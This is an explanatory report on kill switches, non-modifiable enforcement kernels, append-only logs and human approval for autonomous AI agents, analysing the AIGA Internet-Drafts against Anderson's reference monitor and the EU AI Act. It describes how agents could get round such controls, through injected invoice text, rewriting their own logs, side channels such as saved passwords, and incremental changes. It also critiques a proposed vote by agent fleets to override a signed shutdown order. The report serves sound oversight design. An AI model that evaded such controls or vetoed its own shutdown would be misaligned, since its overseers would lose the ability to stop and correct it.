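# Kill switches, non-modifiable kernels and mandatory human approval for highly autonomous AI agents

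## What the four controls are and where the ideas come from

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The tools might be a web browser, a mailbox, a company database or a bank's payment system. Some draft standards and bills would require highly autonomous agents to run under controls they cannot alter. Four controls recur in these texts: enforcement code that every consequential action must pass through, a log that the agent cannot disable, human approval for certain actions, and a kill switch. Aylward (2026) calls for all four in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

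Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, looks up the matching purchase order for each bill, and instructs the bank to pay.

How autonomous this agent is depends on how much of the work the company leaves to its staff. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, an accounts clerk does the work and asks the agent for help with a single bill. At the consultant level, the agent works through the bills and asks the clerk about a supplier it can't identify, and at the observer level the clerk watches the agent work.

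Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult the clerk before every step has little autonomy. They also separate autonomy from reach, since an agent that can use only a calculator may run unattended all day without doing great harm. The invoice agent needs controls because it both runs unattended and has access to the bank account. No sharp line separates "highly autonomous" agents from the rest, and most agents fall short of the top of the scale, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such classifications.

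### The four controls on the invoice agent

An enforcement kernel is a small program, separate from the model, that every consequential action must pass through and that the agent cannot modify. When the model produces an instruction to pay a supplier $800, the kernel checks it against a set of rules and either forwards it to the bank or refuses it. Aylward's draft includes sample rules for payments, which approve amounts up to $1,000 automatically, send larger ones to a finance review board, and deny anything in cryptocurrency.

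The kernel guards against instructions that nobody should carry out, and it does not need to identify what produced them. The model may have misread a decimal point, a fraudster may have hidden text in an invoice to steer the model, or the agent may have found a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but goes against the user's intention. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, lists such shortcuts among the risks of agents.

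The log is meant for losses that nobody would otherwise notice or be able to reconstruct. Drafts usually call for it to be append-only, meaning that a program can add entries but cannot change or remove one unnoticed. It also matters who writes the log, because an invoice agent that keeps the only copy could alter the record of what it did. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares today's agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds that an agent typically writes the transcript of its own actions to a file it can also rewrite.

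At an approval step, the system holds an action until a person or an authorised system allows it. This is meant to catch payments that follow every written rule but are still wrong. For example, the amount may be correct and the purchase order may match, but the finance manager knows that the supplier closed in March. The approval has to be tied to the exact payment, or the agent could get approval for one transfer and make another. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) therefore proposes a design for agents that handle money in which each proposed action gets a temporary authorisation tied to its exact content.

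A kill switch is any mechanism by which someone other than the agent can stop it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that factories and refineries have long had such devices. For AI systems, they can work at many levels, and their target can be as small as one network address or chip or as large as a whole data centre. The company could cancel the invoice agent's bank credentials, cut its network connection, end its process or switch off the machine. Cancelling the credentials would stop the agent from making payments but let it keep reading mail, which may be enough. The switch is meant to stop harm that the other controls have missed and that is already under way.

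None of the four controls is worth much alone. A kill switch is useless if the agent can rewrite it. An approval step needs the kernel to hold the payment back while the manager decides. People will often learn from the log that they need to press the switch, but without a switch, the log can only record money leaving the company's account.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The idea of a small checking program that the checked party cannot tamper with is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, with some of them writing and running their own programs on it. No system on the market could safely separate these users. A panel of specialists studied the problem from February to September 1972, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents its conclusions.

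Until then, computer security had mostly meant putting a barrier around the machine, with locked rooms, protected lines, and staff who all held the same clearance. The panel worried about people already inside. Anderson (1972) explains in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that an external attacker must first gain access, while a "malicious user" already has it and can use the computer itself to get more. An AI agent is in much the same position, as the company deliberately gave the invoice agent its mailbox and its bank connection. The comparison holds even if the agent isn't malicious, because a defence that withstands a hostile insider also withstands a confused one.

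Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the principle that a mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table in which each row is a user or a program, each column is a thing it might use, and each cell gives the permitted kinds of use, such as reading or writing. The invoice agent's row might allow it to read purchase orders, read but not change suppliers' bank details, and create payments up to a limit.

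Anderson put three conditions on the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is void.
- It must always be invoked. Where the designers exempt some programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". All the security rests on this one mechanism, so someone has to be able to establish that it works in every case.

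GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, shows how a system could fail these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for jobs such as reading and writing files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

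Anderson also doubted that attacking a system could show it to be safe, because when testers fail to break in, its security is still unknown. The size condition matters so much because one can attempt a proof if the mechanism is small enough. Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose correctness researchers have formally verified, as evidence that such a proof is possible for a real kernel.

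### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

The easiest way to restrain the invoice agent is to tell it what not to do. The company writes in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task, that the agent must never pay more than $1,000 without asking the finance manager. A good model will usually comply. But the model receives this instruction as text in the same input as the invoices, which come from strangers.

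Li and colleagues assessed rules of this kind against Anderson's three conditions and found that they met none. The model may not follow the rule, so the check is not guaranteed to happen. Text in an invoice can override the rule, so it is not tamper-proof. No one can verify the rule in advance, because its effect depends on the behaviour of a large neural network. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above other text did slightly better, because it partly met the condition of being hard to bypass, but it failed the other two.

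Prompted rules can still be useful without guaranteeing compliance. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that careful prompting and training reduce common attacks, but says they offer no assurance that an agent will keep to a policy over a whole series of actions. A prompted rule lowers the number of bad payments that the model proposes. If the model still proposes one, an enforced rule can stop it, because a separate program compares the amount with 1,000 and does not send the instruction. Wording in the invoice cannot change that comparison, because the program does not take instructions from the invoice.

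Moving the rule into separate code is not enough on its own. In tests of three widely used coding agents, Li and colleagues found checks that covered one tool and left another unchecked. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that a check covers everything only if the agent has no other way to act, a requirement it traces to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. If the invoice agent can also log in to the bank's website with a saved password, it can make payments that the kernel never checks. And if the company uses a second AI model as the checker, that model reads text supplied by the agent, so some of the old weakness returns.

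*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the reference monitor concept specifies where rules must be enforced but not which rules to enforce. A kernel that correctly enforces a limit of $1,000 per payment will still allow forty payments of $990 to the same fraudster.

### The "immutable kernel" and what it rests on

The "immutable kernel" of the AIGA draft is Anderson's monitor with an AI agent in place of the malicious user. Aylward puts the model in an untrusted layer and has the kernel intercept critical operations, such as running code, using the network and changing files. This matches Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. The agent cannot modify the kernel, which matches the requirement that it be tamper-proof. The same kernel also keeps the log, requests approvals from an outside authority and carries out shutdowns, so if it fails, all four controls fail.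 Anderson also requires the monitor to be small enough to verify. The draft's short list of unchangeable constraints doesn't cover the kernel's size, and every extra duty makes the kernel larger and harder to verify.

Aylward calls this kernel a trusted computing base, though strictly speaking it is only one part of that base. The term means all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security rules to hold. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* notes that a system is always trusted for something in particular. A part belongs to the base because the rules depend on it, whether or not it deserves the confidence. In the invoice example, the base includes the kernel, the processor, any system software that could interfere with the kernel, and the store that holds the bank credentials. The model stays outside the base so that the company does not have to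 show that a neural network will always behave correctly. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor rests on many assumptions, including correct identification of users, physical protection of the machine, secure communications and working hardware.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one way to protect the kernel from the rest of the machine. It is an isolated area of the processor, and other software, including the operating system, should not be able to change what runs inside it. A TEE can also provide attestation, which is signed evidence that a particular piece of code is running on particular hardware. The TEE computes a hash of the kernel's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash. An outside party checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys and compares the hash with the one it expects. A bank could require this evidence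 before accepting any payment from the invoice agent.

Attestation shows the bank which code is running, but a kernel with a serious bug produces evidence just as valid as a sound one. The evidence also doesn't cover the saved password or the bank's website.

Controls also break, lose their connection or go down for maintenance, and the designer has to decide what the agent may do meanwhile. If a control is fail-closed, the agent may do nothing that needs the control's permission until it is working again. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), a company's account of its own product, describes a system that works this way. The system denies an action if the kernel is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply whose signature does not verify. The agent does not start if the kernel is missing, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel disappears later. The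 alternative, fail-open, lets the agent act without permission during an outage, which gives anyone who wants to get round the kernel a reason to cause one.

Dobrin and Chmiel also used a proof tool to check, for every possible input, the small function that decides whether requests may proceed after the kernel has been failing. Anderson's size condition was meant to make this kind of assurance possible, though the check covers only one function of the product.

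The two authors concede that failing closed lets somebody halt the agent by overloading the kernel, although the overload cannot get a payment through. For a company that pays invoices, this means some late payments and a few annoyed suppliers. Where people depend on an agent from minute to minute, a refusal can itself do harm, so the designer needs both a way to stop the agent and a safe state for it to fall back to.

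## What the AIGA Internet-Drafts require

The AIGA protocol has no official standing. Its only author, Edward Aylward, submitted it as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each one expires after six months. The first version is dated 1 November 2025 and the revision 26 January 2026. Both have the intended status "informational", and publication with that status would not make either one a standard.

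No IETF working group adopted the protocol. In July 2026, a few weeks before the revision expired, the IETF still listed Aylward's text as an individual submission with no publication stream or responsible director. Its state was "I-D Exists", which, according to the IETF's *IESG States for Internet-Drafts*, means that the steering group has not started processing a draft or has stopped without publishing it.

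The revision expired on 30 July 2026, and Aylward has not filed a replacement. The IETF's directory of current drafts included the revision in April but had no file under that name on 18 November 2026. Interest in the subject has not faded, as the November directory lists more than a dozen drafts with "agent" in the file name under the letter A alone.

*Distributed AI Accountability Protocol (DAAP) Version 2.0* (Aylward, 2025), a predecessor of AIGA, proposed that agents report to an authority every five minutes, or every minute if they are high-risk, and obey its orders to shut down. In July 2025, Aylward asked the IETF group responsible for QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic, to build these functions into QUIC. Lucas (2025), a chair of the group, called it bad practice to put such functions in the transport layer and suggested running the protocol on top of QUIC. The reply did not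 address whether agents should have kill switches. AIGA's messages travel over HTTPS by default, like ordinary web traffic.

### The revision, and another draft with the same acronym

AIGA centres on the Authority, a network of regional hubs that certify agents, approve their actions and can shut them down. Agents check in with their hub at set intervals and send fresh attestation evidence. In the first version, the hub responded to a successful check-in with an instruction to continue and the time of the next check-in.

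In the revision, Aylward adds the liveness token, a short-lived statement, signed by the Authority, that an agent is currently running in a verified state. The token identifies the agent's certified key and the particular installation, and has an expiry time. Anyone who deals with the agent must check the signature, the expiry time and whether the Authority has revoked the certificate. They must repeat the check because an agent can start up in a sound state and be compromised by an attacker an hour later. A bank can refuse payments from the invoice agent just because the agent's token has expired.

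The revision also adds a note under the table of risk tiers that describes it as "illustrative and tunable". The table's time limits and hardware requirements are therefore suggestions, and an Authority could choose others and still follow the protocol. The revision drops the first version's acknowledgement, in which Aylward credited Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with help in drafting and took full responsibility for the content.

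A separate draft of 13 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), is easy to confuse with these two because it has the same author and acronym. Its five pages describe how agents identify themselves on a network. Each agent has a certificate with a hash of its core program, its time of creation and a risk class from 0 to 5. The draft contains no approval flow, review of updates or voting by agents. It expired on 17 July 2026.

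The shorter draft describes a more concrete kill switch than the longer protocol does. Agents in classes 4 and 5, which generate code autonomously or act physically, must run inside a trusted execution environment and send signed hardware evidence every 60 seconds. If a governance server orders termination, the order goes to the secure part of the processor, which makes the agent's memory unusable and erases its keys. Aylward doesn't consider it sufficient to stop such agents in software. The design still depends on the order reaching the processor, and the draft has no rule for what happens if the evidence doesn't arrive on time.

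### Five tiers and four fixed constraints

In the longer protocol, an agent's duties depend on its risk tier. The operator applies to a regional Authority with a description of the agent's intended use and a risk assessment. The Authority then tests the agent and confirms the tier, considering the potential harm, the money at stake, the sensitivity of the data, the agent's autonomy, its ability to modify itself, and how irreversible its actions are.

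| Tier | Examples | Hardware and attestation | Approval | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 Minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Audit only | Every 24 hours |
| T1 Low | Code assistants, creative tools | Software attestation and audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2 Medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a TEE | Asynchronous, 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
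| T3 High | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Several TEEs and a hardware security module | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
| T4 Restricted | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | Air gap and multiparty control | Human in the loop | Real time |

A hardware security module is a device that stores cryptographic keys and signs with them without releasing them. At T3 and T4, the kernel and the model must each run under at least two kinds of TEE, such as one in the main processor and one in a security chip. To run a hidden copy of the agent outside the monitored environment, an attacker would then need undisclosed flaws in two makers' hardware at once.

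Four constraints are fixed, whatever numbers an Authority chooses:

- Kernel code cannot change.
- Logging cannot stop.
- Action approval cannot be bypassed at T2 and above.
- A kill switch must exist.

Taken literally, the ban on changing kernel code rules out security patches, yet Aylward also lists "kernel update" as a class of update. The two are consistent if the ban applies only to the agent. That reading matches the definition of the kernel and lets the operator or the Authority install a new version from outside. One problem remains, because the only procedure for updating kernels begins with a proposal from the agent.

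The two lowest tiers have a more serious gap. Every kernel must run in a TEE, a hardware security module or "equivalent certified infrastructure", but the table accepts software attestation at T0 and T1. In software attestation, the kernel computes a keyed fingerprint of its own code together with a fresh random number from the Authority. An altered kernel that has kept the key and a copy of the old code can compute the same fingerprint. Perhaps "equivalent" infrastructure would prevent this, but the term is undefined. The gap probably matters for a code assistant at T1, which runs programs on its user's machine, though it may not matter much for a chatbot.

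The fixed rule against bypassing approvals starts at T2. T1 agents also need approvals but are not bound by that rule. T4 agents must run on air-gapped machines, which have no network connection, yet they must also make real-time check-ins and may not operate offline. A dedicated line only to the Authority would satisfy both requirements, though most engineers would no longer call that an air gap.

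### A $4,800 payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier $4,800. It would probably belong in T2, next to the trading bots. The authorisation flow has eight steps:

1. The application attempts a critical operation. The kernel must intercept code execution, network use, file changes, new processes, cryptographic operations and the allocation of computing resources. Payments are not on this list, but the instruction to the bank travels over the network.
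2. The kernel intercepts the call. To apply a rule about dollars, it also has to recognise this particular network request as a payment of $4,800.
3. The kernel looks in its local store of cached policies. If it has a valid policy for the action, the action goes ahead. A payment of $800 could end here, since a sample rule approves amounts up to $1,000.
4. With no such policy for $4,800, the kernel asks the Authority. The request gives the type of action, its details, the context and a risk assessment by the agent itself. At T2 the request joins a queue, and the application receives the answer "pending". At T3 or T4 the operation would block until a reply came.
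5. The Authority compares the request with its policies and a risk score. The sample rules send a payment of this size to the finance review board.
6. The Authority replies with one of three decisions: allow, deny or defer to a human. Here it defers and sends a ticket number for the review.
7. The kernel enforces the decision, so the payment waits.
8. The kernel logs the attempted action and the decision.

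The flow ends before anyone has decided whether to allow the payment. Aylward defines no message whose stated purpose is to return the board's decision to the kernel. The "policy directives" that check-in replies may include could carry it, or the agent could ask again later and receive permission. The board has no deadline, there is no rule for what happens if it never answers, and it is unclear who sits on it. The Authority runs both the rules and the approval service, so a private company's payment may have to wait for outsiders who know nothing about its suppliers.

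The agent's assessment of its own risk is another weak spot. If the model writes it, the untrusted part of the system influences whether a person reviews the request. The message format would also allow the kernel to compute the assessment instead.

As written, step 3 allows an action to proceed if a valid cached policy exists, even if that policy forbids the action. The step must be meant to require a policy that permits the action.

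### Approval by software

At T3, approval takes 100 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to read a request about a power station and decide on it. The figure makes sense as a deadline for the Authority's software, which can reply within that time that the request needs human review. The operation then stays blocked while people consider the request.

In the revision's note on the tier table, Aylward instead equates the approval column with issuing liveness tokens, so the 100 milliseconds would be the time for renewing a token. This removes the clash but creates worse problems. The protocol would have no time limit for approving actions, and "human in the loop" at T4 would mean that a person signs off on the state of the agent's software without seeing what the agent is about to do. The terms "synchronous" and "asynchronous" also come from the rules on approving actions. The 100 milliseconds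 is therefore better read as a deadline for software.

On that reading, AIGA requires human approval in far fewer cases than "human sovereignty", one of its design principles, suggests. The Authority may escalate high-risk requests to people, but the flow does not require it to. Individual policies can require human approval, as the payment rule does, and T4 has a human in the loop as standard. At T3, the tier for critical infrastructure and AGI, software can approve any request not covered by such a policy. Some approvals need two or more regions to agree, but those regions may also be using software to decide.

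Cached policies further reduce the number of fresh approvals. When the kernel finds a permissive policy in its cache, it allows the action without contacting anyone. This appears to conflict with the ban on bypassing approval at T2 and above, unless a policy from the Authority counts as advance approval for a whole class of actions. That is a reasonable way to run a payment system, and the Authority doesn't have to handle a request for every $12 bill, but it means that nobody has approved the particular payment.

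This repair does not extend to T4. The cache check comes before any request to the Authority, with no exemption for agents that must have a human in the loop, so a weaponised agent with a suitable cached policy could act with no human present. An Authority could avoid this by never issuing cached policies to T4 agents, but the drafts do not require it to.

The word "asynchronous" is also ambiguous. The action may wait in the queue, or it may go ahead while approval is pending. At T2 the action must wait, because going ahead before approval would violate the fixed constraint. No constraint determines which meaning applies at T1.

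### The log and the "explainable state report"

Each log entry describes the action, the method of authorisation, the context and the result. The kernel signs it and includes a hash of the previous entry, so if an entry is later changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. Agents upload their logs at intervals that depend on their tier, and the Authority checks for broken links and missing sequence numbers. Every hour, each regional hub publishes a single hash summarising its audit logs, and the hubs check one another's hashes. There is a small gap because logging comes after enforcement, so a crash between the two could leave a completed payment with no entry. Writing one entry before the action and another after it would close the gap.

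For T3 and T4, Aylward adds an "explainable state report", a detailed account of the agent's reasoning. The kernel produces one when the model makes a high-risk decision or an internal anomaly appears, and the Authority can demand one at random for the agent's next few operations. Aylward says that having the agent's TEEs sign the report gives "hardware-level proof" that it honestly reflects how the agent thinks. Attestation can only establish where the report came from, because the program it identifies can still write a misleading explanation.

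### Updates, wardens and a human board

Aylward treats self-modification as the riskiest thing an agent can do. An agent requesting a change to its software submits hashes of the altered code, a list of new capabilities and test results. Five different AI systems, called the "Warden Triumvirate" despite their number, then examine the proposal in parallel, each isolated from the outside.

If three wardens classify the change as low-risk, the Authority approves it automatically and issues a token for the modification. If any warden flags a high risk, or the wardens disagree, the proposal goes to a Human Review Board. In the example given, three of the board's five members must sign.

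If three wardens vote "low-risk" and two vote "high-risk", one rule approves the update and the other sends it to the human board. Escalation has to take priority, because otherwise a lone warden's objection would have no effect. Three "low-risk" votes would then approve an update only if the remaining wardens failed to answer. The heading "Low-Risk Consensus" supports this reading. But it would let one faulty or overcautious warden send every trivial change to the board, even though the wardens are there to spare people that workload.

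Aylward relies on the wardens to counter two threats. The first is governance fatigue, in which an attacker floods the reviewers with requests until they approve a malicious one. Automatic approval of harmless changes helps with this. The second is incremental compromise, in which many small approved changes together bypass the controls. Automatic approval may make this worse, because each change looks low-risk alone and no rule requires the wardens to compare the agent with the version that the Authority first certified. Periodic recertification might detect the cumulative change. Showing the wardens every change since the last certification would be better, but that would be an addition to the protocol.

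Replacing the core model always requires human review and a new certification, whatever the wardens decide, so this rule must be read as an exception to automatic approval. Any increase in capability also requires recertification, and an agent must pass adversarial tests before it may use functions such as internet access or arbitrary code execution.

At T3 and T4, the rules for individual actions call for synchronous approval when an agent modifies its own code. At T3, the decision must be made in 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a five-person board to collect three signatures. The two procedures can work together if the agent obtains its modification token first, over hours or days, and the synchronous step only checks that the token is valid.

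Approved updates go out in stages. The new version first goes to a few agents, or runs alongside the old one without affecting anything, and then goes to more agents. The Authority can order an agent back to an earlier version at any time.

### Stopping and restarting an agent

Aylward defines three shutdown modes. In a graceful shutdown, the agent saves its state, closes its connections and uploads its logs. An immediate shutdown ends all operations and broadcasts an emergency signal. In restricted mode, the agent keeps running but may only communicate with the Authority while it awaits instructions.

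The rules for working offline give a second definition of restricted mode, which also lets the agent carry out "pre-approved safe operations". A self-driving car, for example, could pull over only under this definition. The broader definition works in both places if the list of safe operations can sometimes be empty, but then somebody has to decide what belongs on the list for each type of agent.

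The order to stop can come from the Authority as a signed command, from the operator as an authenticated emergency stop, or from the kernel itself. The kernel gives the order when an integrity check fails, when it detects tampering, or when it cannot reach the Authority. The protocol does not specify which of the three modes each trigger should use. An operator who presses the emergency stop on the invoice agent presumably wants an immediate shutdown, while a kernel that has briefly lost its connection should probably use a milder mode.

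The Authority can also shut down a whole fleet, such as all T2 agents in one region of North America. This requires signatures from several regions, so that one compromised hub cannot switch off thousands of vehicles. Collecting the signatures delays the shutdown in an emergency, and the drafts do not specify how many regions must sign or how long they may take.

After a shutdown, an agent cannot restart without a token from the Authority, which may attach conditions such as installing a patch. This applies even when the operator ordered the shutdown. A company that halts its invoice agent for ten minutes to look into a strange bill would need outside permission to turn it back on, so some companies would hesitate to shut an agent down. Exempting precautionary stops would fix this, but an operator could use the exemption to restart an agent the Authority would have kept off.

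### Losing contact with the Authority

An unreachable Authority is one of the conditions that make the kernel shut the agent down. Elsewhere, Aylward allows T0 and T1 agents to work offline indefinitely and upload their logs when the connection returns. T2 agents may continue for an hour on cached approvals. T3 agents must enter restricted mode after five minutes, and T4 agents may not operate offline at all.

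These rules are consistent if the shutdown trigger takes effect only once the offline allowance has run out. Restricted mode is one of the three shutdown modes, so a T3 agent that enters it after five minutes follows both rules. At T0 and T1 the trigger would never take effect. For T2 the outcome after an hour is unspecified, and restricted mode is the natural choice. Aylward's earlier protocol was more careful because it required a missed check-in to trigger an evaluation of whether to shut down, rather than an automatic shutdown.

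The new liveness tokens can conflict with the offline rule. A T2 agent normally checks in every five minutes, so its token may well expire long before its offline hour is over. An agent with an expired token is no longer trusted to operate at its tier, yet the offline rule allows it to continue. The best fix is to let the agent keep acting on its own while outside parties refuse to deal with it. For example, a vehicle with an expired token can keep driving, but a bank that checks the token refuses the payment. This works only if every outside party checks tokens, and it makes a cached approval useless for any action that depends on an outside party.

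The failover rule is harder to fix. If one regional hub goes down, the agent connects to a backup hub and operates in restricted mode. A T2 agent is then allowed to do almost nothing, even though it could work normally for an hour if it had found no hub at all. Perhaps restricted mode was meant only for the moments before the backup hub takes over, but the text has no such limit.

In a long outage, T2 and T3 agents across a region would reach their time limits. Under the restart rule, any that had shut down completely would stay off until an Authority was available to issue restart tokens.

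### Network quarantine

Quarantine is for agents that do not cooperate, meaning those that fail certification, repeatedly violate the rules or fail a kernel integrity check. The Authority publishes a signed list of quarantined agents every 15 minutes. Cloud companies refuse them service, and internet providers filter their traffic. Operators face fines, civil liability and the loss of insurance cover. They can appeal to an independent review board, which has a faster procedure for emergencies.

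Filtering at internet providers is technically difficult because the filters work on network addresses, while Aylward identifies an agent by its cryptographic key and expressly not by its network location. The protocol doesn't link keys to addresses, so someone has to find out which address an agent is using. The agent may share that address with hundreds of unrelated customers or move to a different one. Cloud companies have less difficulty because they can check the agent's certificate before serving it.

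A filter that blocks everything would also cut the agent off from the Authority, so it could not receive orders to roll back or shut down. Exempting the Authority's addresses would solve that.

Much of the enforcement depends on people outside the IETF. Aylward wants certification to be the cheaper choice. Operators who comply would get legal protection, lower insurance premiums and access to government contracts, while those who do not would face full personal liability. An Internet-Draft cannot create these incentives. Legislatures would have to change liability law, insurers would have to offer the lower premiums, and internet providers would have to agree to do the filtering or be legally required to.

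### Agents that vote on their own shutdown

The peer consensus failsafe applies to agents at T3 and T4. If a fleet receives a valid, signed shutdown order from the Authority but the agents' internal policy marks it as anomalous, the agents vote over a network of their own. Aylward's example is an order to shut down a hospital. If more than 75% reject the order (at least sixteen in a fleet of twenty), the whole fleet ignores it, enters restricted mode and alerts the Human Review Board.

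The vote is meant to protect against an Authority that an attacker has taken over. That is a fair worry, since anyone who controlled a kill switch for hospitals could do great damage. But a fleet-wide shutdown already needs signatures from several regions. If those regions are honest and have good reason to stop the fleet, the vote lets the machines veto their decision, and T4 includes weaponised systems.

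The threat model makes this harder to defend. Aylward counts an Authority as compromised if it is hacked or "legally compelled", and names the failsafe as a defence in both cases. The vote would then be meant to resist, among other things, a court order that the Authority must carry out.

Each agent signs its vote with a protected key, so an outsider cannot add votes from invented agents. But the vote can still be wrong, because agents in a fleet often run the same model with the same policy, and the fault that made the shutdown necessary may be present in all of them.

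Several readings of the rule reduce the problem but do not remove it. The kernels, rather than the untrusted models, could do the voting under fixed policies, which would fit the phrase "internal policy". The operator can still use the emergency stop, because the vote covers only orders from the Authority. The fourth fixed constraint requires only that a kill switch exist, so a switch that the fleet can overrule does not strictly violate it.

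The result of a successful vote depends on which definition of restricted mode applies. Under the narrow definition, the agents stop all work and wait for instructions from the Authority, even though they have just decided not to trust it, and the hospital still loses its systems. Under the broad definition, the agents continue with safe operations, which keeps the hospital running but would also let a dangerous fleet keep running if its list of safe operations is too permissive.

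The failsafe is incompatible with a kill switch that works against an agent's will. The rule alerts the human board, but it sets no deadline for the board to respond and does not state that the board can enforce the original order. Aylward would have to change the rule, for example by letting the vote delay the order for a few minutes while the board confirms or cancels it, and by making shutdown the default if the board does not answer.

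## How other standards and frameworks specify the same controls

Other texts specify the same four controls, ranging from the EU's AI Act, the only binding law among them, to private proposals by single authors. Nearly all require that a person be able to correct or stop an AI system, but few require that the system be unable to prevent that person from doing so. The AI Act includes this second requirement in its preamble but not in its articles on logging and oversight.

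### Who has to comply, and from when

The AI Act's logging and human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine, or because of its intended use. The National Law Review mentions uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

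The invoice agent probably falls outside both groups, so the two duties may not apply to it, even though it moves a company's money unattended. They do apply to a program that only ranks job applicants. Autonomy matters once a system is classed as high-risk, because its oversight must then match its risks, context and level of autonomy, whereas in AIGA autonomy helps decide the tier itself.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law,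 gives the same two dates for the logging duty.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament notes that they had published one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

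CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN forecasts publication at the end of May 2027, which would give companies about six months to adopt it before the first deadline. DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments until 7 October 2026 on the German edition of its draft on human oversight, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

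International bodies are developing standards in parallel with the European ones. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, reached its final draft in spring 2026, and the European logging draft relies on it. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is also a draft.

The remaining texts are voluntary. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has published an Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, a 55-page guide that extends the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) is a draft specification for software that supervises agents, relevant only to people who build or use that software.

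Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 have no more official standing than AIGA. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies records that an operator could show to a regulator. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a check before each action, which is stricter for riskier actions. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes a control system for agents that trade services with one another. Sato and Howlett put "Standards Track" on their front pages, but this is only the status they hope their drafts will reach.

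### What has to be in the log, and who can switch it off

The European Commission's *Article 12* legally requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article does not specify who writes the log or whether the system may alter it, so an agent that keeps its own transcript in a file it can rewrite could arguably comply.

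The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These are the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

CEN's draft standard is more demanding. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. (A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.) If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also has a clause on protecting logs, which Article 12 does not cover. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a log could show that an approval never came.

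Sato's draft has the strictest rule. A "governing enforcement component", which is an enforcement kernel under another name, must write and sign the records automatically, and no agent, application or person may suppress, change or delete them. The component can take three forms:

- At level 1 it is a library inside the application. Sato concedes that the guarantee is then only "probabilistic".
- At level 2 it is a separate, isolated process that holds its own signing key.
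- At level 3 it runs in attested hardware and must also send a summary of every session to an outside append-only log.

The level 3 rule requires that the summary be created and the session closed in one indivisible step, even when someone has decided to terminate the session. The component may not confirm the closure until the outside log has the summary. Taken literally, the rule means that an outage at that log could hold open the session of an agent that someone is trying to stop. A failed submission triggers a critical alert, but it would be safer to let the agent stop first and file the summary afterwards.

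Sato also says that these records satisfy the "traceability requirements" of Article 12(3), and invites operators to cite the draft as evidence of conformity. The draft is not suitable evidence, because Article 12(3) covers biometric identification and requires details, such as the database consulted, that Sato's session summary does not list. An Internet-Draft also cannot create a presumption of conformity.

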